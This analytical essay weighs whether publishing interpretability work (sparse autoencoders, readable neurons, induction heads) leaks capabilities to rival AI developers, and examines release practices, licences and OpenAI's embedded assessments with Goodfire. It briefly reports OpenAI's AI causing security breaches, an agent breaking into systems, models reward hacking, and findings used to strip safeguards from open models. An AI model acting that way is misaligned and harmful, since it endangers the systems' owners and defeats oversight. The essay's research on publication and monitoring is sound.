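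Developers can withhold much of the evidence about how fast their models are improving. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, the evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. METR also concluded that Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* had understated the acceleration.

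This shows that Anthropic thinks some knowledge about its research would help rivals, but it doesn't show that the knowledge concerns interpretability. METR attributes most of the speed-up to AI systems that help with the research. Readers of the redacted version can't tell whether interpretability tools contributed to the rest.

Some evidence also counts against a large secret benefit. DeepMind cut back its work on SAEs, which it probably wouldn't have done if they had been making Gemini much better. Alibaba published its gated attention and its mixed results with Qwen-Scope, so at least one company with a commercial interest has reported both successes and failures. Hidden gains are more likely to come from ordinary uses, such as when an engineer uses a probe to find out why a training run went wrong and never publishes the result. Such uses could add up, but they would depend more on a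 company's own staff than on a rival's publications.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high. If better methods account for most of the progress, there is reason to care even about rare insights, and more of a leading company's advantage consists of knowledge, which a competitor can copy more easily than a data centre.

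Fast progress also shortens the lead that a small improvement gives. Suppose a company halves the compute it needs for the same result every six months. A finding that saves 5% of that compute would put it about two weeks ahead of its normal progress, while one that halves the compute would put it six months ahead. Most of the gains measured so far would be closer to the first case. Kaplan's statement therefore gives more reason to worry about rare, large insights, but little reason to worry about small ones.

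### What a short record can prove

In another forum exchange, when Hyena was new, one participant claimed that transparency research had had almost no effect on capabilities and challenged the others to name a major advance it had decisively influenced. The best answer was Hyena, whose benefits were then mostly unproven. Today someone could cite the short convolution, but "decisively" would still be too strong, since Mamba-3 does without it.

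Suppose the sceptic is entirely right about the past. The following numbers are made up to show how much that would prove. Safety teams have published 30 independent interpretability results, and none has led to a lasting capability gain. If each result has a probability p of producing one, the chance of 30 failures in a row is

(1 − p)^30

This chance falls to 5% when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or about 0.095. At 95% confidence, the record therefore rules out only success rates above roughly 10%. Lower rates are consistent with it, as the table shows.

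| True success rate | Chance of no success in 30 results | Chance of at least one success in the next 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 97% | 10% |
| 1% | 74% | 63% |
| 5% | 21% | 99% |
| 10% | 4% | over 99.9% |

If the true success rate is 1%, thirty results would most likely all be failures, but the next hundred would probably include a success. That one success could also be worth more than all the other results combined. If 99 results each save a rival 0.01% of its training costs and one saves 20%, that one accounts for about 95% of the total savings, which an average taken before it appeared would have missed.

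Real results often aren't independent, as with H3 and Hyena, so 30 related failures would rule out even less than the table suggests.

But the calculation doesn't show that interpretability is dangerous either. Papers on optimisers, training data or computer chips could also contain a rare and valuable insight, and those fields have already produced many successes. A rival's researchers have limited time, so an interpretability paper helps them only if it is more useful than what they would otherwise have read or tried. A low success rate makes that less likely. The chance of a rare success is therefore a better reason to examine unusually promising findings than to fear every interpretability paper.

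### Neurons that people can read

Most of the disappointing results concern SAEs and may reflect flaws in SAEs themselves. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested SAEs on artificial data built from known features. Three of four leading designs found only 7% to 9% of these features, although their reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well using mostly the wrong features. A better tool might succeed at tasks where SAEs failed, so the results so far may be a poor guide to what it could do.

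Nick Cammarata of Goodfire thinks that the network itself is a better tool than sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Researchers adopted SAEs because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), by Cammarata, argues that this was largely a misreading. A preliminary study of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Roughly 90% had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started had found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

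Many neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things began by detecting something simple. One first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls this recursive generalization. The exact percentages depend on how strictly one defines a single function and whether one counts weak activations, so Cammarata treats them as a rough guide. Anthropic researchers separately reported in November 2026 that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

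If people can interpret neurons directly, AI agents could study many of them in parallel without first training a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Interpretability work would then take fewer resources for both safety teams and competitors.

Whether it would make models more capable is a separate question. In Cammarata's clearest example, helping a model learn better made it easier to interpret, rather than the reverse. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an old image classifier, were easy to interpret. Engineers later improved the architecture to help deep layers learn, which also raised the share of easily interpreted neurons to between 99% and 100% with the same model size and training data.

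A developer might still use this connection in reverse, by mapping unreadable neurons to find where an architecture needs work. This could help if such neurons are a symptom of a layer that learns badly, but it would add capability only if the map revealed faults that the developer's ordinary measurements miss. InceptionV1 doesn't prove that a map can do this, because engineers found the improvements without one.

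### OpenAI's interest in Goodfire

Acquisition talks offer a different kind of evidence, because a company that considers paying billions for an interpretability startup probably believes its work is useful. *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'* (The Information, November 2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, spoke several times with Goodfire, which Anthropic had backed. *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, from the same outlet, reports that the talks covered an acquisition or a partnership, and that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

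Goodfire's current sales can't easily explain such a price. At list price, $5 billion would buy a year of Silico for more than 400,000 users. A buyer would have to expect much more from the technology, want the researchers, or want to keep them from a competitor.

The timing of the talks suggests that OpenAI was interested in Goodfire for safety and debugging. According to The Information, they took place in a summer when OpenAI's staff were struggling to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. Goodfire works on such questions, as it did with Ai2's preference data. OpenAI also found a use for Goodfire without buying it. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November 2026, names Goodfire as one of four outside organisations that will examine the alignment, safeguards and monitoring of its models.

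Altman's interest in readable neurons fits either explanation, since he might want to find out why an agent broke into a computer system or why a model fails at a task. The two aims also overlap commercially, because cautious customers won't buy an agent that might attack their systems. A company could spend a great deal repairing such a fault and end up with a model that is easier to sell but no better at mathematics or programming.

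The reported price of more than $5 billion may be better evidence about the value of Goodfire's published work than about OpenAI's motives. OpenAI could have copied the published methods without paying, so its considering that price suggests that it saw most of the value in what Goodfire had not published, including the skills of its staff.

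## Which interpretability releases developers treat as safe to share

Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Alibaba have much the same practice for releasing interpretability work. They share papers and code, release trained tools for models that anyone can download, and withhold whatever they have trained on their closed models. None of them has explained this practice in detail. It protects facts about their products fairly well but does little to prevent capability leakage, since the clearest leak so far began with an ordinary research paper.

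### What a rival receives

| Release | Could a rival apply it to its own model? | Usual practice |
|---|---|---|
| Method paper | Yes, after rebuilding the tool | Publish |
| Code | Yes, if it can read that model's activations | Publish, set up for open-weight models |
| Trained tools for an open-weight model | Only if it builds on that model | Publish |
| Findings about a closed model | Sometimes, if its model works the same way | Publish a selection |
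| Trained tools for a closed model | No | Keep |
| Training recipe that uses internals | Yes, with some adaptation | Publish tests on open models, say little about products |

Developers are most willing to publish interpretability methods and findings, such as Anthropic's induction-head study, which influenced the short convolution in competitors' products. They guard the tools for their closed models most carefully, although a rival could do almost nothing with those tools.

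Developers can also use findings about a competitor's closed model. Alibaba's recipe for writing safety data starts from an Anthropic finding about how Claude learns to refuse. Alibaba had no access to Claude's activations, but it only needed to guess that Qwen works the same way and test that guess.

Alibaba and Goodfire have described their training recipes in enough detail for a competent team to copy them. But they tested the recipes on models of at most 70 billion parameters, and Alibaba hasn't said which of its released models, if any, it trained this way. The papers show rivals what worked in experiments, but they don't reveal what a leading company found worth using in its largest training runs, which would probably be more useful to know.

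### Why an SAE needs its model

An SAE takes a model's activations as input, and only the model can produce them. The example code that Alibaba supplies with *Qwen-Scope* therefore needs the weights of Qwen3-30B-A3B, which it loads first. It runs the words "The capital of France is" through the model and copies the residual stream after one layer. It then multiplies each activation, a list of 2,048 numbers, by the encoder's weights and keeps the 100 largest of the 131,072 results.

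A rival can't substitute its own model, even one whose activations also have 2,048 numbers, because each training run produces different directions for the same concepts. In the "Ctrl" example, the SAE's "keyboard key" feature has the direction (1, 0, 0, 0). A rival's model might store that concept along (0, 0, 0, 1), which is the direction of this SAE's "abbreviation" feature. The rival could try to learn a translation by running the same texts through both models, but it doesn't have the original model.

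Ding, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *REINS SAE*, warn users of their SAEs that the files are not language models and don't include Qwen's weights. Qwen-Scope has no SAE for Qwen3.5-4B, so Ding and colleagues trained one, with a reconstruction error of about 11% and almost no dead features. Because Qwen's weights are public, other people could have made similar SAEs at some expense even if Alibaba had kept all of its own private.

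An SAE trained on one model may also be useful for others in the same family. Alibaba says that SAEs trained on a base model are usually reasonable for studying its post-trained versions, and six of the seven models in *Qwen-Scope* are base models. Barez and colleagues were more cautious about using an SAE on a different checkpoint. If Alibaba is right, any company that sells a fine-tuned Qwen could use these SAEs, including companies that compete with Alibaba for customers.

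SAE files for a closed model would also reveal something about its size. The shape of the encoder's table gives the length of an activation, which engineers call the model's width, and a complete set with one SAE per layer gives the number of layers. In a standard transformer, each layer has roughly 4 × width² parameters in attention and 8 × width² in the MLP, so

parameters ≈ 12 × layers × width²

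This rule leaves out the matrices that convert tokens into activations and back. The next table applies it to five of the models in Qwen-Scope, whose true sizes are public.

| Model | Layers | Width | Estimated parameters | Actual parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28 | 2,048 | 1.4 billion | 1.7 billion |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 4,096 | 7.2 billion | 8 billion |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 64 | 5,120 | 20.1 billion | 27 billion |
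| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48 | 2,048 | 2.4 billion | 30 billion |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 40 | 2,048 | 2.0 billion | 35 billion |

The rule estimates the size of the first three models fairly well. It fails badly for the last two, which are mixture-of-experts models that use only about 3 billion of their parameters for each token. However, its estimates for those two are close to that 3 billion, which largely determines how much compute each token takes. Companies that sell access to closed models rarely disclose such figures, so avoiding their disclosure is a plausible reason not to release the SAEs.

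A rival would learn less about training data from the files. Training an SAE lowers its loss most when features go to text that appears often, so a surprising number of features for contract law suggests that the developer used a lot of legal text. But to know what the features mean, a rival would need either the model or a published list of labels. The SAE may also have been trained on different text from the model. In Alibaba's case the two sets of text are close, because it trained the SAEs on samples of its in-house pretraining data. A public catalogue of features with example passages could reveal more than the SAE itself, though a developer can avoid this by taking the passages from public text.

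### What each developer has released

OpenAI published its SAE paper in June 2024 with code, a website for browsing features, and trained SAEs for GPT-2, a model whose weights had been public for years. It didn't release the SAE it had trained on GPT-4. In November 2025 it published work on a different approach, training small transformers with nearly all their weights at zero so that the remaining circuits are easy to follow, and released the code and models.

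Google DeepMind has shared the most trained tools. Gemma Scope, released in July 2024, contains more than 400 SAEs for Gemma 2, and training them took about 15% of the compute used to train Gemma 2 9B. It also includes transcoders for Gemma 2 2B. Transcoders are similar to SAEs but predict an MLP's output from its input. Gemma Scope 2 followed in December 2025, with SAEs and transcoders for the Gemma 3 models.

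In March 2025 Anthropic described how it had traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku using transcoders, which are interpretable replacements for a model's MLPs. In May it released code for doing the same on open-weight models. To trace circuits in Gemma 2 2B, the code uses transcoders from Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope, so one developer's release directly helped a competitor's safety research.

| Release | What the developer shared | What it kept | Reason for sharing |
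|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's SAEs, June 2024 | Paper, code, SAEs for GPT-2 | The SAE for GPT-4 | To let others test and extend the method (inferred) |
| Gemma Scope, July 2024 | SAEs for Gemma 2, transcoders for Gemma 2 2B | Any SAEs for Gemini | High training costs limit researchers outside industry |
| Anthropic's circuit tracing, May 2025 | Code for open-weight models | The tools trained on Claude | To help more people study models, because understanding lags behind capability |
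| OpenAI's sparse models, November 2025 | Paper, code, small models | Any equivalent for its products | To let others test and extend the method (inferred) |
| Gemma Scope 2, December 2025 | SAEs and transcoders for Gemma 3 | Any for Gemini | To help safety researchers study complex behaviour |
| Qwen-Scope, April 2026 | SAEs for seven Qwen models | The pretraining data; any SAEs for models above 35 billion parameters | To support research and speed up practical work on models |

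None of the four companies gave a specific reason for what it withheld, so the reasons have to be inferred from what each one did. Confidentiality fits every row of the table, because the shared tools are for models that anyone can already inspect, while the withheld ones are for models that the company sells or hasn't released. Fear of helping competitors build more capable models fits less well. A company worried mainly about that would have hesitated longer to publish papers on how transformers work, and might have been willing to release an SAE for an old closed model.

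Google and Alibaba may also have a commercial motive, since a company choosing an open-weight model to build on might prefer one that comes with debugging tools. Alibaba comes close to admitting this in *Qwen-Scope*, which invites developers as well as researchers to find new applications. Alibaba mostly offered its SAEs as development tools rather than as safety work, so a rival that uses them to improve its model has hardly benefited from a leak.

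OpenAI's sparse models are probably the safest release in the table. They need far more computing power than ordinary transformers to perform equally well, so nobody would copy the design to get a stronger model. The researcher Stephen Casper argued in 2023 that many interpretability methods trade performance for readability in this way, and that publishing those methods might be especially important.

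### Qwen-Scope's terms of use

Qwen (2026) called the Qwen-Scope collection open when announcing it on 30 April, but the files come under Alibaba's own licence, with an added warning that is more restrictive than "open" suggests. Alibaba prohibits using interpretability tools "for non-scientific research purposes to interfere with model capabilities" or to produce or spread harmful content, including pornographic or violent material and anything contrary to "socialist core values". Violators automatically lose their authorisation, and the project's owner has the final say over what the statement means. *SAE Res Qwen3.5 27B W80K L0 50* (Deng, Wang et al.) carries the same warning for the 27-billion-parameter model's SAEs, so the wording is probably standard for the release.

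The part about capabilities is hard to interpret. A software company might fine-tune Qwen3-8B with the SAE loss to stop its customer-service bot from slipping into Chinese. On a strict reading, this breaks the rule because the company has deliberately changed the model's behaviour for a commercial purpose. Yet Alibaba's page for the SAEs lists model training and optimisation among their intended uses. "Interfere" may be a loose translation of a term that means damaging a model or tampering with its safeguards. A cautious competitor would ask for written permission, though a small startup might not notice the clause.

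The warning would be hard to enforce, because the fine-tuned model runs without the SAE and an outsider who tests it can't tell how the company trained it. The warning also doesn't stop a company from reading the paper and training its own SAEs, as JD.com did with Qwen3-8B for its data-selection method. Alibaba has restricted only the files, and the evidence so far suggests that the ideas in the paper are more useful to a competitor.

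The rule against harmful content addresses misuse, which is a separate risk from capability leakage. People have used published interpretability findings to weaken safeguards in open-weight models.

### Deciding case by case

Safety researchers argued about publication most actively in early 2023, just after the H3 and Hyena papers came out. Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan concluded at the time that no general rule would work, and that researchers should compare how much a result helps alignment with how much it helps capability. They recommended sharing results with little capability potential widely, and showing risky ones first to a few trusted people and organisations who could help judge them.

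They thought that interpretability had so far caused very few capability gains, because most progress came from high-level insights and trial and error. But they didn't find this very reassuring, since better tools would probably help both sides and the lack of gains might only mean that the tools were still weak. They also expected a small number of decisions to account for most of the impact, so even if five minor papers do no harm, a major one still could.

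Their test is easy to apply to most types of release. An SAE for Gemma or Qwen helps many safety researchers and gives a rival little that it couldn't make itself, so it should be shared widely. Code usually passes for the same reason. Trained tools for a closed model fail, mainly because outsiders can't run them. Publishing them would help so few people that even a small loss of confidentiality outweighs the benefit.

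Findings and methods are hard to judge because someone has to predict how other people will use them. Nobody could have been expected in March 2022 to foresee that work on induction heads would lead to the short convolution in 2026's hybrid models. But a reviewer could have noticed a warning sign in the induction heads paper, whose smeared-key experiment included a small, working change to the transformer. An explanation that comes with a working architectural improvement deserves closer review than others, and checking for such an improvement takes minutes.

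If Anthropic had noticed the risk and left the experiment out, H3's builders would still have had the main account of induction heads and the recall test, and they might have got the token shift from the RWKV project anyway. Safety researchers, however, would have lost some of the best evidence that induction heads cause in-context learning. The experiment carried both the risk and much of the scientific value, so a cautious reviewer would have had to weigh one against the other.

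Hobbhahn and Chan also predicted that a sparse coding scheme, the family of methods that includes SAEs, would advance capabilities less than a fundamental insight that let people read superposed features everywhere in a network. SAEs have produced modest gains, so the prediction has held up so far. Cammarata's claim that most neurons are already readable is closer to a fundamental insight, if it is correct, so the SAE record is not a good reason to release it without scrutiny.

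Choosing a smaller outlet limits how far a finding spreads less than one might hope. Hobbhahn and Chan ranked outlets by audience size, from private documents to conference papers, and noted that a forum post can go viral. Anthropic published its induction-head study on its own website rather than in a journal, and H3's developers found it within months.

### A network of people who promise not to use the results

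Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, wanted stricter rules for sharing powerful results. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023), he supported interpretability research but didn't think all of it should stay public forever. He proposed a network across organisations whose members would share freely with one another and commit not to use what they learned to advance capabilities.

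Soares thought interpretability researchers would eventually have to keep their work private, but did not want them to do so immediately. He guessed that the field was not yet near insights that would greatly improve models, and accepted that secrecy would slow the field's growth. But if interpretability ever became good enough to make a real difference to safety, he expected it to produce serious capability gains before then. He also thought that openly published capability research was a much bigger problem and should become private first.

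The proposal suits findings and methods, which a rival can use without more help. It adds little for trained tools tied to an open-weight model. Deciding who could join would be difficult. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Alibaba employ many of the people who do this research, and all four companies sell models. Their interpretability researchers could promise not to pass results to the colleagues who train the next model, but part of their job is now to find out what went wrong in training. Excluding them would cut the network off from most of the people who can study the largest models, but if they joined, it would have to rely on each company to keep the results from its training teams, which outsiders can't check.

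Secrecy doesn't stop a developer from using what it finds. If Anthropic discovers a better architecture while studying Claude and tells nobody, its rivals don't get stronger, but Anthropic can. Someone replying to Soares welcomed this possibility because it would give a developer that cares about safety an advantage over those that don't, but admitted that the developer would then have all the responsibilities of leading the race. Whether that is better than leakage depends on how much one trusts the company and on whether its lead would push the others to hurry.

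Another commenter objected that the proposal treats interpretability as a search for one big insight, when much of it is tool-building. Tools improve because thousands of people use them, complain and fix small things, as happened with the software libraries used to train neural networks. This commenter would accept AI capabilities being six months ahead of schedule in five years if everyone could by then easily look inside their models. That trade seems reasonable for code and trained SAEs, but the argument is not much help in deciding about papers, because a reader needs the idea only once.

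In a thought experiment from the same period, an interpretability lab studies the latest models and never releases anything. The lab can't speed up its rivals, but it also can't make anyone's model safer unless it builds models itself. Almost every serious proposal for secrecy therefore involves sharing results with somebody, and the debate is about who should receive them.

### Keeping the field open

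Neel Nanda, who now leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, thought in 2023 that researchers worried too much about publishing. In his view, interpretability had done little for capability or alignment because people weren't yet good at it. Getting better would take a large field, including academics who are excited about making models stronger, and he thought nobody could build one while requiring every paper to do no harm.

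Nanda did not dismiss the risk, and suggested asking whether a result would directly help capabilities work without also improving people's understanding of models. Nanda was concerned about the direct effects of some results, including induction heads. Indirect effects, such as someone building on a basic insight years later, seemed too difficult to trace for the attempt to be worthwhile. Nanda also thought choosing good projects mattered more than choosing what to publish, because work that is too dangerous to share is usually not worth doing. Casper made much the same point.

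Most of the later evidence supports this, at least for the tools that safety teams have released. Gemma Scope's SAEs helped researchers at other companies choose training data, but the measured gains were small. Training on model internals was the area where Nanda expected gains in both capability and alignment, and he thought researchers should do it anyway. Goodfire's and Alibaba's experiments have mostly fixed faults in models without making them more capable overall.

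The short convolution is a difficult case for Nanda's view because it reached large commercial models and was partly an indirect effect, the kind Nanda considered too hard to predict. The view still holds if such cases are rare and other researchers would have found the same thing soon afterwards, which seems likely here. It would be harder to defend if explanations regularly led to new architectural ideas. One commenter on Soares's post suggested that this could happen as models get more expensive, because trying random changes would cost more and developers would have more reason to look for ideas in research that explains what a network is doing. Alibaba's quick use of its own work on outliers is an early example, though no safety team could have withheld that work.

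Some participants drew the opposite conclusion from the induction-head work. One called it great research but thought publishing it had probably done harm, because improving models is easier than understanding them and far more people are paid to improve them. This person preferred invitation-only workshops to papers that seek wide attention. Nanda replied that attention was a major reason to publish, since it draws talented people into safety work. Neither had data on how many readers went on to improve models and how many went into safety research, and nobody seems to have collected any since.

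### Secrecy policies

Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, published a secrecy policy in July 2022 that sorted its projects into secret, private and public. That December, its researchers posted early results on using sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to separate superposed features. The post helped start the work that led to Gemma Scope and Qwen-Scope, and Lee Sharkey, who co-wrote it, also worked on the 2023 SAE paper by Cunningham and colleagues. So even a company with an unusually strict policy published one of the field's most influential ideas. That was probably the right decision, because SAEs have added little to capability, but Conjecture couldn't have known this at the time.

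Google DeepMind has become more secretive about its research in general. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that the company had tightened its internal reviews and could hold back strategically important papers on generative AI for six months. Current and former researchers said the company wanted to keep an advantage over competitors. Interpretability seems to have been less affected. DeepMind's team published its disappointing SAE results about a week before the report, and released Gemma Scope 2 and its new strategy that December. This suggests that the company doesn't regard most of its interpretability work as strategic, though outsiders don't know how many papers it has withheld.

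An embargo has some advantages over permanent secrecy. If the compute needed for the same result halves every six months, as in the previous section's example, a rival that receives a compute-saving trick six months late saves only half as much with it, and may have found an equivalent in the meantime. Safety researchers also have to wait six months, which matters little for a finding about an old model but a good deal for one that would help someone monitor the models in use now.

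Developers may leave some research unpublished because they lack time to write it up, not because they want to keep it secret. Writing a paper takes weeks that researchers could spend on the next model's problems. A former OpenAI employee has written that most of the company's safety work goes unpublished and that the company should release more.

Goodfire has described its methods in detail and in early 2025 released SAEs for two Llama models, but it charges for its Silico platform and for work on a customer's own model. In September 2026, its *Models know when they're reward hacking* presented probes that detect when a model games its scoring instead of doing the task, along with a full paper. Its study of Ai2's preference data was public from start to finish because Ai2 had already released the data. Judging by how it sells its work, Goodfire presumably shares some of what it knows about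 applying its methods only with customers, but it doesn't seem to have published a rule for what it holds back.

### OpenAI's agreement with Goodfire

Goodfire's most important restricted arrangement so far is with OpenAI, which had earlier explored buying it. Under a programme OpenAI announced in November 2026, Goodfire's researchers will work inside OpenAI and use Goodfire's platform to study the internals of OpenAI's models. OpenAI can redact confidential information from what the outside organisations in the programme publish and can ask them to delay publication.

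*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of Goodfire's role, which is to monitor and debug training runs and study alignment, mainly so that OpenAI's own researchers can use the findings to improve safety. Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns as the work continues. Mowshowitz says this looks a lot like contract work, but is glad either way that OpenAI is getting more help with interpretability.

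Goodfire may face conditions similar to those of the other assessors, which have described theirs more fully. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project for which the nonprofit takes no payment. OpenAI sees the report before release and can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It can say publicly if the restrictions affected its conclusions, and an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board gets the complete report. According to Mowshowitz, Apollo Research has agreed that OpenAI may ask it to remove even the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because the finding is unfavourable.

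OpenAI has used such powers sparingly at least once. When METR (2025) reviewed the company's safety testing of gpt-oss, OpenAI asked for one material change, to a mention of differences between a published paper and an earlier draft, because it considers its drafts confidential. METR removed the reference and says its conclusions stayed the same. But that model's weights were already public, whereas Goodfire will look at the internals of models in training, where almost everything interesting is confidential.

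Critics have complained more about access than about redaction. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says the assessors have very narrow scopes, only two of the four seem free to talk to employees, and none can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

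The agreement keeps rivals from seeing findings about how a leading company's largest training runs go wrong and what fixed them, which would probably be the most useful type of release for them. A method that stops a run from failing would save OpenAI money and might count as intellectual property that it can redact. If the same method also reveals that a model was hiding something, the public may get the conclusion without enough evidence to check it. This is nearly the reverse of Soares's network, because the results go first to people at a company that builds frontier models and intends to use the findings.

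Some knowledge may still reach competitors through Goodfire's staff, who also work for other customers. Even if they follow every confidentiality rule, they could learn in a few months at OpenAI which kinds of fault to look for first. OpenAI's protocols for the assessors include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.
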